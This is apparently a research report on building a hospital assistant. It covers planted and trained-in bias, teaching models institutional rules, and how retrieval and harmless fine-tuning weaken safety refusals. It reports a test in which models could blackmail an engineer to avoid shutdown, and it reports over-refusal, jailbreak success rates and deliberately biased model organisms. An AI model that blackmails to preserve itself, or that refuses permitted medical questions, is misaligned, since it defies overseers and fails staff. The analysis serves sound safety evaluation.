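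*How to train your model organism* (2026) shows how training can bias a medical model. The researchers deliberately trained Llama-3.1-8B to have one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for the young, or giving low doses to Asian patients. For each bias, they used 1,500 generated cases with the relevant patient characteristic and 500 without it. These datasets are larger and far more one-sided than a hospital would write by accident, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training causes such a bias. It does show why average accuracy is a weak check, since a test set with few patients from the group that triggers the bias may miss it.

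The hospital can look for these habits before training. Staff can sort the examples by the patient's sex, age and ethnicity, then count how often the answers in each group recommend a drug, add a warning or refer the patient to a doctor. A pharmacist can then decide whether each difference has a medical reason.

### Training on balanced examples

Where there is no medical reason for advice to differ between groups of patients, the hospital can write training examples in pairs. The two questions differ only in the patient's group and have the same answer, so the group no longer helps the model predict it. With preference tuning, the preferred answer gives the usual advice, and the rejected one changes it because of the group. The training set also needs cases where the advice should differ, for example because the patient is pregnant, or the model may learn to ignore facts that matter.

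Zhang and colleagues tried preference tuning on 8,000 dialogues about gender, each with a less biased and a more biased reply. The table shows gender bias on ambiguous questions, with zero meaning neutral.

| Model | No retrieval, before | No retrieval, after | Stereotyped documents, before | Stereotyped documents, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.0 | 6.3 | 24.0 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.7 | 3.4 | 14.7 | 10.1 |
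| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.4 | −1.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

The training helped all three models, but it didn't protect them from a biased corpus. After tuning, stereotyped documents still more than tripled Qwen2.5-7B's bias score. A hospital that uses this training would still have to check its documents for bias.

Both the training and the test were about gender, so the results don't show what happened to bias about age, religion or disability. Other experiments give reasons to test for those biases separately. Unfair documents about one group affected answers about another in Hu's study, and fine-tuning can have side effects far from the subject of its examples.

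Training against bias can also make a model less capable. Chu and colleagues report results for BERT, a much older and smaller model, after all its weights were fine-tuned to reduce bias. Its score on a test of several kinds of stereotype moved from 58.2 to 51.5, where 50 is neutral, though the gender part of that score didn't improve. But its score for preferring a meaningful sentence to an irrelevant one fell from 84 to 58 out of 100. In another comparison, training small added layers against bias moved the stereotype score further from neutral, from 57.6 to 60.3. The hospital should therefore rerun its accuracy tests after any training meant to reduce bias.

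### Evidence from medical models

Choosing a model with medical training doesn't guarantee unbiased answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 medical exam questions, first as written and then with an opening sentence that gave the patient's sex and race. Across six versions of that sentence, the answer changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. MedGemma 27B and OpenBioLLM 8B are both medically trained, but of the six models, MedGemma changed its answer least often (16.0%) and OpenBioLLM most often. The models differ in size as well as training, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of medical training on bias.

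The figures also overstate the problem to an unknown degree. The added sentence described a 45-year-old whenever the question didn't begin with an age, even if the case was about a newborn. Sex is sometimes medically relevant, a model may give a different answer when asked the same question twice, and no clinician checked the results.

The experiment also gives a reason to distrust a model's explanations of its answers. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues asked each model for a small, realistic change to a case that would make a different answer correct, such as doubling a patient's weight in a question about a dose. MedGemma answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly but produced a valid change in only 63.3% of attempts. If a model often can't identify what would change its answer, output stating that a patient's race played no part is weak evidence that it didn't.

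### Finding the cause of a difference

A count of changed answers measures instability, but the hospital also needs to know whether the changes favour one group. Suppose it runs 300 of its paired questions about Clarke and Kowalski, and in 18 pairs the assistant gives adequate advice to only one of the two patients. If each patient gets the inadequate advice nine times, the assistant is unreliable but shows no sign of favouring either. If Kowalski gets it 14 times and Clarke four, McNemar's test gives (|14 − 4| − 1)²/18 = 4.5, so the imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance.

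Staff can next compare the passages the search returned for each version. A name or a mention of an interpreter changes the question's vector, so the search may find the pain protocol for one patient and a page on translation services for the other. Staff can then put the same passages in both prompts and run the pairs again. If the difference disappears, the search caused it, and removing irrelevant personal details from the search query may fix it. If the difference remains, staff can repeat the test on the untuned model with the same passages. A difference that appears only in the tuned model points to the training examples. If it appears in both models, it probably comes from the vendor's model or from the passages, which a pharmacist can read and check.

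## Making the assistant follow the institution's rules

A hospital's rules of conduct are harder to build into an assistant than its facts, because the assistant has to apply the rules to questions that don't mention them. It may quote the gifts policy when a nurse asks for it, but draft a thank-you letter for an £80 hamper without mentioning the gifts register. The hospital can supply the rules in the prompt, train the model on examples written from the rules, or use internalisation, which trains the model to follow a rule document that is no longer in its prompt.

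### Quoting a rule and following it

A search may miss the gifts policy when a user requests a thank-you letter, because the request barely resembles the policy. Even when the search finds the policy, the model may repeat it instead of applying it. Achintalwar and colleagues gave retrieved passages both to an untuned model and to one trained on IBM's conduct guidelines. In one test, an employee whose brother ran an AI start-up asked what insider information about a new IBM fund to send him. The untuned model replied with a definition of inside information, while the tuned model's answer began with "None".

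Many rules also need judgement. The code of the financial company S&P Global, excerpted in *Align on the Fly* (2023), tells staff to consider whether accepting a gift might suggest improper influence on a business decision, whereas the hospital's gifts rule contains a number. Applying IBM's ban on working for a competitor requires knowing which companies compete with IBM. A model can also reach the right decision in a few such cases for the wrong reasons. Weller and Barkett's *Whose Alignment?* therefore measures whether a model reproduces the policy behind an organisation's decisions, and reports large differences between models.

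A model can get better at following a policy while getting worse at answering questions about it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, trained a model on worked examples of tasks governed by a policy. As they increased the number of examples from 1,000 to 30,000, the share of tasks the model completed correctly rose from 16% to 47%, but its score on questions about the policy fell from 59 to 13 out of 100. They suggest that this kind of training hard-codes solutions to tasks without giving the model a real understanding of the rules. A quiz on the gifts policy would therefore be a poor test of whether the assistant follows it.

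### Putting the rules in the prompt

*Align on the Fly* describes an early system that searched for the relevant rules each time someone asked a question. The researchers collected 957,778 rules, nearly all from Chinese laws and regulations, with 2,376 from company and professional codes. An embedding search found the rules closest to each question, and the software put them in the model's prompt. The researchers tested 15 models of the time on five sets of multiple-choice questions.

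Most models improved when given the search results. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 94.7% on questions it had written from individual laws. It reached 97.8% when the researchers instead supplied the exact laws behind the questions, so imperfect search lowered its accuracy by about three points. The drop was 7.5 points for the largest Llama 2 model.

The rules helped GPT-4 much less when the questions were about everyday situations. One test involved classifying a person's behaviour in a described scene as expected, acceptable or out of place. GPT-4 scored 56.1% without retrieved rules and 56.6% with them. Two of the Llama 2 models gained more than 11 points, but no model scored above 57%. On a set of basic moral questions from a Chinese school subject, six of the 15 models did slightly worse with the rules than without.

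The gifts rule resembles the everyday scenes, since nobody asking for help with a letter describes the request as a question about conduct. The hospital can make the rule easier to find by indexing it under typical situations as well as its own text. Staff could write 20 or 30 requests that the rule covers, such as thanking a family for theatre tickets, and the software would return the rule whenever a new request resembled one of them. The hospital can instead put the few rules that matter most in every prompt.

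A model with every rule in its prompt may still break some of them. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues gave models the complete rules of invented companies, about 29 per company. On requests that involved several rules, nine recent models failed 33.1% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 had the lowest failure rate, 15.9%. In most failures, the model either gave the help the rules required but added something they prohibited, or avoided what they prohibited but left out the required help.

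Rules that require a step before the answer were the hardest for seven of the nine models. On requests written to elicit an answer before that step was complete, the failure rate was 55.2%. Suppose a patient gives a nurse a watch, and she asks the assistant whether she may keep it without telling anyone. The assistant should first ask what the watch is worth, but a model with this weakness would tell her that she may keep it and then ask about its value.

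These rates are higher than a hospital should expect in ordinary use, because the researchers chose requests that put rules in conflict. When a language model wrote test requests from the policies without this guidance, two models failed on only 4% of them. But the problem also occurs outside invented companies. Liu, Hu and colleagues wrote 30 difficult requests for each of three public chatbots run by US cities, and 44 of the 90 answers broke the cities' published rules.

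Models are particularly weak at following prohibitions. In a January 2026 version of *Compass*, seven leading models refused only 13% to 40% of the requests designed to get round an organisation's list of forbidden subjects.

The wording of a policy also affects how well a model follows it. Liu, Wang and colleagues generated policies in which the right action depended on conditions nested one, two or three deep. For policies covering 12 kinds of task, the success rate of Qwen3-32B, an open model, fell from 71% with one level of conditions to 11% with three. As an example of nesting, a gifts policy might say that staff must register gifts over £50, unless the giver is a relative, except where the relative works for a supplier. The hospital could rewrite this as a list of separate cases, each with its own outcome, which would make the document longer but require less reasoning from the model.

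### Training on examples written from the rules

If the model doesn't apply a rule that is in its prompt, the hospital can train it on examples. Achintalwar and colleagues argue that training on the policy document itself would teach a model the vocabulary of the rules but not how to apply them, so they turned IBM's 306 rules into examples of requests that employees might make.

The guidelines already contained some questions with answers, headed paragraphs and boxes describing particular situations. These gave the team examples of only two kinds of task, summarising and answering questions. The team showed these examples to large open models, which wrote 100,000 more covering a much wider range of tasks. After removing malformed examples and setting a small share aside for testing, the team had about 76,000 left, or roughly 250 for each rule.

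The team also wrote scenarios about a few of the rules. In one, an employee called Asha politely declines to tell a good friend about a confidential deal. Language models then wrote similar scenarios for every rule. To check that the examples covered the whole document, the team mapped the people, organisations and assets mentioned in the rules, and expected each to appear in at least one example. The map can also supply facts that the rules assume but don't state, such as which companies are IBM's competitors.

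The team then trained one of IBM's Granite models on the question-and-answer examples. Because the tuned and untuned models both had retrieval, any difference between them came from the training. In one comparison, an employee asked for help planning time for volunteer work as an open source developer. The untuned model's answer included a warning against letting the volunteering affect the employee's performance at IBM. The tuned model's answer included an instruction to follow IBM's guidelines on open source work, though the employee hadn't mentioned them. The hospital wants its assistant to bring up relevant rules in the same way when a nurse asks for a thank-you letter.

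Achintalwar and colleagues give only a few such comparisons and no success rate, so a hospital can't learn from their article how often the training works, or how often a tuned model mentions a rule that doesn't apply. A hospital that copies the method should measure both, for instance by requesting some letters about gifts and some about other things. It should also check the generated examples. Reading all 76,000 is impractical, but a reviewer could read 20 for each rule and discard all the examples for any rule that the generating model got wrong.

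### Training the policy into the weights

Distillation from a prompted teacher means nobody has to write the training answers. Wu, Fang and colleagues used it for safety policies. A strong model wrote requests that would break the policy, and the student learned to respond to them as a copy of itself did with the policy in its prompt. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The share of unsafe answers is averaged over four tests, and the general ability score over tests of knowledge, science and mathematics. The harmless requests are ones that only sound dangerous.

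| Version | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8 |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0 |
| Distillation | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6 |

Both kinds of training made the model much safer than the prompt did, and distillation caused fewer needless refusals and less loss of general ability than supervised fine-tuning. The pattern was similar in specialised fields. The original model gave full answers to 99.9% of safe financial questions, the distilled version to 99.3% and the fine-tuned version to 85.6%. On a medical exam, accuracy was 58.9% for the original, 57.3% after distillation and 46.0% after supervised fine-tuning.

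The averages for unsafe answers depend heavily on jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's rules. With the policy in its prompt, the model gave unsafe answers to fewer than 0.4% of openly harmful requests, so training had almost nothing to improve there. Compared with the prompt, distillation lowered the rate from 33% to 12% on one jailbreak test and from 43% to 15% on the other. Hospital staff rarely try to trick their own assistant, so the hospital would probably gain less from training than the averages suggest. Distillation's advantage over the prompt was also smaller on the other two models tested, 3.4 points for a 3-billion-weight Llama and 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

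Surprisingly, the distilled student model was safer than the prompted teacher model it learned from. One likely reason is that Wu, Fang and colleagues gradually updated the teacher's weights to follow the student's, so the teacher also improved during training. The student may also have learned refusal from clear cases and then applied it to disguised ones.

These policies mostly concern what a model should decline to do, whereas the gifts rule requires it to add something to a harmless answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues studied policies that prescribe actions. They generated rule documents for an assistant that looks up records, calculates values from them and submits the results. They first continued the model's pretraining on paraphrases of the policy, questions about it, and invented situations in which its conditions apply. They then used supervised fine-tuning on worked examples. The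 table gives the share of tasks that two models completed without a wrong action.

| Model and depth of conditions | Untuned, policy in prompt | Tuned, 1,000 worked examples | Tuned, 30,000 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, one level | 7% | 57% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, three levels | 1% | 36% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, one level | 82% | 44% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B, three levels | 53% | 16% | 47% |

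Training greatly improved Qwen2.5-32B, which could hardly use the policy when it was in the prompt. But the worked examples also gave it practice at looking up records and submitting results, so the gain can't all be due to learning the rules. Qwen3-32B could already follow the policy in the prompt, and after training it did slightly worse without the prompted policy than it had done with it before. It reached 58% on the harder policy when the worked examples contained its own reasoning instead of reasoning written for it. Each of these results comes from a single run.

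For a model that already follows its prompt, the main benefit of internalisation is a shorter prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues cut the input by up to 97.3%, and they report that some real policy prompts contain about 50,000 tokens. On a more realistic test of a shop's customer service, Qwen3-32B completed 27.0% of tasks with the policy in its prompt and 28.7% after internalisation, with about a third less input. The hospital's gifts policy may be only a page long, in which case the saving would be trivial.

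In this design, the prompt must also contain a code identifying the policy, which a search or routing system would have to supply. This kind of internalisation therefore doesn't solve the hospital's original problem, because something still has to recognise that a request for a thank-you letter falls under the gifts policy.

### When the gift limit changes

Suppose the hospital lowers the limit for registering gifts from £50 to £30 on 1 January, and a nurse asks for a letter thanking a patient for a £40 bouquet. In December the assistant could just write the letter, but in January it should also mention the register.

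The hospital's existing test questions wouldn't detect an assistant that still used the old limit unless it stated that limit in its reply. They concern a £20 box of chocolates, an £80 hamper and a present of unstated value, and the right answer to each is the same under both limits. Staff need to add questions about gifts worth between £30 and £50.

If the gift limit is in the system prompt, staff can update it by changing one number. If the assistant retrieves the policy, they replace the page and remove the old one from the index. If the hospital trained the model on examples, staff have to find and correct every answer that states the old limit or concerns a gift between £30 and £50, then train the model again. A model that has internalised the policy also needs retraining.

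Until retraining finishes, the hospital might try to correct a tuned model by putting the new limit in its prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this kind of correction on Qwen3-32B with the harder policy. In one test, the prompt named the policy the model had learned and listed the parts that had changed, as the hospital would for the gift limit. In another, the prompt contained a complete new policy.

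| Test | Untuned, rules in prompt | Tuned, 1,000 worked examples | Tuned, 30,000 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 53% | 16% | 47% |
| Parts of the policy changed | 53% | 9% | 25% |
| Whole policy replaced | 53% | 7% | 5% |

After training on 30,000 examples, the tuned model succeeded only 5% of the time when its prompt contained a complete new policy, compared with 53% for the untuned model. Its score on a general test of following instructions hardly changed, so a hospital that ran only that test would not notice that the model had lost nearly all of its ability to follow a different policy.

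The partial change is closer to the hospital's case. The tuned model still had to remember the unchanged rules, so the fairest comparison is with its own 47% success rate, which the change cut by almost half. A model given supervised fine-tuning without the earlier stage of pretraining did worse, and never succeeded after a partial change.

The scoring may overstate how often the model would fail on a question about a single gift, which usually depends on one value. Each task required five correct values, so one mistake meant failure. If mistakes on the five values were independent, a success rate of 47% would correspond to 86% accuracy on each value, 25% to about 76%, and 5% to about 55%. Even so, an assistant that gets the limit wrong in a quarter of cases isn't fit to use. The policies were also artificial, with instructions such as adding up the even numbers in a record, and the model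 was not the one that training had improved. The hospital should run the same test on its own model before relying on a correction in the prompt.

Putting the original policy back in the prompt can also reduce accuracy. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled system prompts and other guidance into small models, then put the same text back in the prompt. Accuracy fell in 8 of 14 set-ups, and the models got questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the text. A hospital that restores its policy to the prompt as a precaution might therefore make its assistant worse.

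The cause, they argue, is that distillation trains only the student's answers without the text and leaves its answers with the text unconstrained. Their remedy adds a penalty to the distillation loss:

penalty = β × KL(p(y | x; θ′) ‖ p(y | C, x; θ′))

Here C is the policy, and KL measures how far the model's answers with the policy in the prompt are from its answers without it. The software treats the answers without the policy as fixed, so the penalty changes only the answers with it. With β at 0.5 in most set-ups, the penalty reduced the harm in 12 of the 14, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points. But a model trained to give the same answer whether or not the old policy is in its prompt might also respond less to a new policy, so the hospital should also test it with a changed limit.

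A safer design is to train the model to apply whatever limit the prompt gives. Each training example would include a gifts rule, with a limit of £30 in one, £75 in another and £120 in a third, and the right answer would depend on that limit. The model could then get low loss only by reading the number. None of these experiments tested this design, but it avoids teaching the model a fixed limit that a later prompt has to override.

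The problem might eventually become less serious if models could internalise documents faster. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes a method intended to convert a document into a change in a model's weights almost instantly, and suggests safety and alignment prompts as prime candidates for this. If the method worked reliably for rules, the hospital could produce a new adapter on the day the limit changed, but would still have to test it before use.

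### Teaching the reasons for a rule

The hospital's training examples could show only what the assistant should do about each gift, or they could also explain why. The gifts rule exists because presents can influence, or appear to influence, decisions about care or purchasing. A model that has learned this reason might mention the gifts register when a supplier offers a free conference place, even if every training example was about chocolates and flowers.

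Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024, trains a model to reason explicitly about its safety rules. The model learns the text of the rules and practises recalling and applying the relevant ones before it answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that this work concerns general safety rules, which are less varied than the procedures a business asks an assistant to follow.

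Anthropic has tested whether explanations help more than examples of good behaviour alone. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Clauday's summary, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses reduced the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, while training on the same responses with the ethical reasoning included reduced it to 3%.

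The training also worked when its subject was quite different from the test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes a dataset in which the user, rather than the model, faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model gives advice. Clauday reports that 3 million tokens of such advice improved behaviour as much as 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on cases resembling the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

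This is good evidence that reasons can help a model behave well in unfamiliar situations, but it comes from older Claude models and concerns serious ethical failures, not office procedures. Practice on cases also helps, especially when examples are scarce. When Liu, Wang and colleagues left the invented situations out of their pretraining data, success on the harder policy fell from 16% to 9% with 1,000 worked examples, and from 47% to 44% with 30,000.

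Teaching a model the reason for a rule can undermine the rule when it has a fixed threshold. The model might conclude that a £60 scarf from a patient who has already gone home can't influence anyone, and so not mention the gift register. Hospitals set a limit partly so that staff don't have to make that argument about each gift. The training examples should explain the rule's purpose but apply the limit exactly, even where the purpose seems not to matter. For a rule without a number, such as S&P Global's, the model has to rely more on the reason, and the best training material is probably examples of difficult decisions with the reasoning written out.

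### Who decides what the rules are

Vendors train general models to avoid harms that most of their customers worry about. Achintalwar and colleagues argue that this training can't cover every institution's needs and sometimes conflicts with those needs. For example, a medical assistant shouldn't treat the names of body parts as obscene, and a system that handles complaints has to keep working when customers swear. Achintalwar and colleagues see further training by the institution as a way to move power from vendors to the communities that use the models.

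That gives the institution power over its staff and customers, so it matters who exercises that power. Achintalwar and colleagues start from documents that an organisation has already discussed and adopted. But turning a document into prompts or examples requires further decisions. If a patient gives a nurse two £30 presents in a week, it might be unclear from the old policy whether they count as one gift of £60. A developer who writes a training example about this has to choose an answer, and the assistant will then apply it to everyone. Developers should send such questions to the committee that owns the policy, and the committee should add its answers to the published text.

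Rules can also conflict, and a model will resolve the conflict even if nobody has specified how. Achintalwar and colleagues quote the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that power over users is "prima facie illegitimate and unjustified" if it depends on trade-offs inside a model that nobody can inspect or direct. They propose training a separate scoring model for each value, having the organisation state how important each value is, and tuning the assistant accordingly. This makes the intended priorities explicit, though only testing can show whether the tuned model follows them. Priorities written in a system prompt need the same testing, but staff can at least read them.

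The law has to come before the institution's rules. Suppose the hospital's press policy tells staff not to discuss incidents until a review is complete, and a doctor asks for help writing to a patient who received the wrong dose. In England, health care providers have a legal duty to tell patients about incidents that cause significant harm. A search might return only the press policy, and a model trained on that policy might discourage the doctor from writing. The system prompt can state that legal duties take priority, but the assistant won't always recognise them. It is safer for the hospital's lawyers to check the policies before anyone indexes them or trains on them, and to add the exception to the press policy.

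Conflicts with users' interests are harder to settle because the institution may be within its rights. Achintalwar and colleagues mention a bank that doesn't want its chatbot to discuss competitors' products. A customer might be better off with one of those products. The bank can reasonably limit what the chatbot covers, but the chatbot should say that it covers only the bank's own products, so the customer knows to look elsewhere. No internal rule would justify deceiving the customer by claiming that the bank's loan is the cheapest available.

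### Who answers for mistakes

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong information from its website chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after the journey.

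Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told the customer. The tribunal rejected this, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning could apply to an assistant built by any method. It also suggests that an institution may still be liable for its assistant's wrong answer when the answer comes with a link to the correct policy.

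The hospital's assistant serves staff, so if a nurse doesn't register a £40 bouquet because the assistant used the old limit, the hospital has to decide whether to discipline her. It would be fairest to settle this before launch, for example by promising not to discipline staff for following the assistant's incorrect advice in good faith.

To investigate such a case, the hospital needs a record of what the nurse asked, the full prompt, the answer, and the versions of the model and the policy. If the limit was in the prompt, the record will show whether the assistant was given the wrong number or ignored the right one. If the limit was in the weights, staff can look up which training examples the hospital used, but they can't tell from the record which examples led to the answer.

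## What happens to refusals and safety training

The hospital relies on the vendor's safety training to refuse harmful requests that its own policies don't mention. Both retrieval and fine-tuning can weaken these refusals, even when every document or training example is harmless. The loss varies widely between models, and its reported size also depends on how researchers count refusals. Some use a judge model to decide whether each answer is unsafe. Others search for phrases such as "I cannot" and count any reply without one as a failure to refuse, even if the reply is useless.

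### Unsafe answers from harmless documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five Wikipedia paragraphs found by keyword search. They instructed the models to use only those paragraphs when provided, and used a judge model to assess the answers. Most models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

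Harmful paragraphs can't explain most of this increase, since the search returned one for only 5.3% of the questions. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for five of the models.

| Model | No documents | Only safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
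| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

An unsafe document sharply raised the risk of an unsafe answer, but unsafe documents were so rare that about 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came with safe documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety barely changed when the documents were safe, so the loss of safety isn't inevitable. Gemma-7B seemed to become safer, but it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions, probably because it was bad at using the documents.

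An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when the retrieved documents were safe. In some, the model used the documents for a harmful purpose, such as using a page on how to counter climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In others, it added harmful information from its weights, despite the instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that summarising sources is too different from the conversations in safety training for that training to carry over.

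### Which documents do the harm

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, chose the documents themselves to separate the possible causes. They asked each model 346 harmful questions whose answers were in Wikipedia, under four conditions: with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked it, and with unrelated harmless documents. The table gives the share of questions for which each model correctly supplied the harmful information.

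| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Whether the documents included the answer mattered most. By the majority vote of three judge models, too, all five models gave harmful replies most often when the answer was there. Every model was safest when the documents were unrelated, so a longer prompt doesn't by itself weaken refusals. But many of the replies with unrelated documents declined only because the documents lacked the information, and the same model might comply if the search returned something more useful.

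With documents on the same topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful replies about as often as without documents, or less often. Phi's rate rose slightly, and Qwen's rose clearly. One Qwen reply included a note that the documents didn't contain the answer, followed by the answer from the model's weights. An and colleagues described the same behaviour.

The two studies differ on how much harm safe documents do. An and colleagues labelled a paragraph unsafe only if two judge models agreed, so some of their "safe" paragraphs may have contained part of an answer. The studies also tested different models. Retrieval can also change how models rank on safety. Qwen was the third safest of the five without documents and the least safe when the documents contained the answer. A hospital therefore can't rely on a vendor's safety scores if they come from tests without retrieval.

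A hospital's protocols would contain nothing relevant to most harmful requests. The risk is greatest for subjects that the documents cover, such as drugs, overdoses and self-harm. A nurse may need the emergency page on overdoses, so it has to be in the corpus, but it could also help someone who wants to hurt themselves or another person. In the *RAG-Safety-Bench* experiment, Ministral and Qwen gave more harmful replies about suicide and self-harm when the answer was in the documents. The hospital should write harmful requests about the subjects its documents cover and test the assistant on them with the relevant pages in the prompt.

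It also has to write its own tests for privacy and medical advice, because *RAG-Safety-Bench* covers neither. The permission filter on the search is still the main safeguard against revealing a neighbour's test results.

Models can also have the opposite fault and refuse harmless questions. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes this in retrieval systems and tests models by mixing harmful passages into the prompt. A hospital assistant with this fault might refuse to tell the emergency nurse what dose of the painkiller is toxic because the overdose page mentions suicide.

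Giving a model its own search tool adds another risk, because the model can write harmful queries. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that models, including Gemma models of every size from 1 to 27 billion parameters, became less safe when they could retrieve documents. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that harmful answers tended to follow unsafe queries, and that training models to write safer queries reduced harmful answers without making the models less useful.

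### Harmless training data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on ordinary public instruction data could weaken a model's refusals, as *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) recounts. Later studies mostly agree that refusals weaken but disagree about how much.

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights on several kinds of harmless data and averaged their refusal rates over seven tests. Of the 16 tuned versions, 15 refused less than before. Mathematics data lowered the average refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44. Medical data lowered it by 24 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 16 for Llama-3.2-3B. Refusal rates often differed between tests. For example, the medical version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of harmful requests on one test and 22.1% on another.

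In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) found much smaller losses. The study covers 216 runs with three models of 1 to 2.6 billion weights, trained on medical, legal or financial data. One model, TinyLlama, refused none of the 200 harmful requests even before this training. For the other two, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of requests they didn't refuse by 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest increase was for Gemma-2 2B after medical training, from 1.5% to 11.8%. Paramkusham used only direct requests, while some of Seth and colleagues' tests disguise the request, which may explain part of the difference.

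The first version of Paramkusham's paper had reported a collapse in refusals. The scoring software looked for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the models often wrote a curly one, and those refusals were counted as compliance. The reported compliance rate for the legal version of Llama 3.2 1B was 70.2%, but the corrected rate was 10.2%. A hospital that detects refusals by searching for phrases should read a sample of the replies that its software marks as failures to refuse.

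Even a small training set can weaken a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), models that had refused every harmful request in a test fulfilled more than half of those requests after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Choosing examples that conflicted less with the safety training lowered the share of requests fulfilled in one model, but only from 83% to 54%.

### Models with medical training

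In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) found no clear evidence that medical models are safer than the general models they were made from. They gave 14 medical models and their general versions 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Seven of the 14 medical models broke medical ethics less often than their general versions, and the average difference was small enough to be chance.

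Whether fine-tuning made a model safer or less safe often depended on who had done the training. The UltraMedical models were safer than the original models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was safer with 27 billion weights and less safe with 4 billion.

Two other studies found only losses in safety, but each covers few models. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese, medical training lowered Qwen3-8B's safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 and Qwen3-32B's from 6.40 to 4.85. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that a medically trained Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure tested.

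General safety tests can miss a loss of safety in the institution's own field. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusals on a general test fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on requests that invited unfair lending, the share of answers that used a protected characteristic such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 67% to 96%. The model was already weak in this area before fine-tuning, when it refused only 8.3% of these requests.

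### Why harmless training weakens refusals

One explanation is that safety training is shallow. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* cites research finding that it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that starts with "I'm sorry" usually goes on to refuse, and one that starts to answer usually keeps answering. Fine-tuning on examples of the hospital's house style could therefore weaken refusals, because every example gives the answer in its first sentence.

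Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights during training. They first trained a copy of the model on unsafe answers, and called the change in its weights V. They then trained the original model, with weights θ, on harmless data and measured how far it had moved in the same direction after t steps:

drift = (θₜ − θ) · V / ‖V‖

Qwen3-8B drifted throughout training on 5,000 harmless examples. Most of the drift came early, while the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 even though the drift had slowed. The model seems to stay fairly safe up to a certain amount of drift and then become unsafe quickly, so a hospital that tests refusals only once, early in training, could miss the later drop.

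Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Safety Offset Learning* that another cause is training a model to answer harmless questions it used to refuse, which can make it more willing to answer harmful ones. This matters to the hospital because it wants the assistant to answer the nurse's question about toxic doses. A training set meant to stop needless refusals should also include similar requests that the assistant must still refuse.

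### Emergent misalignment from bad advice

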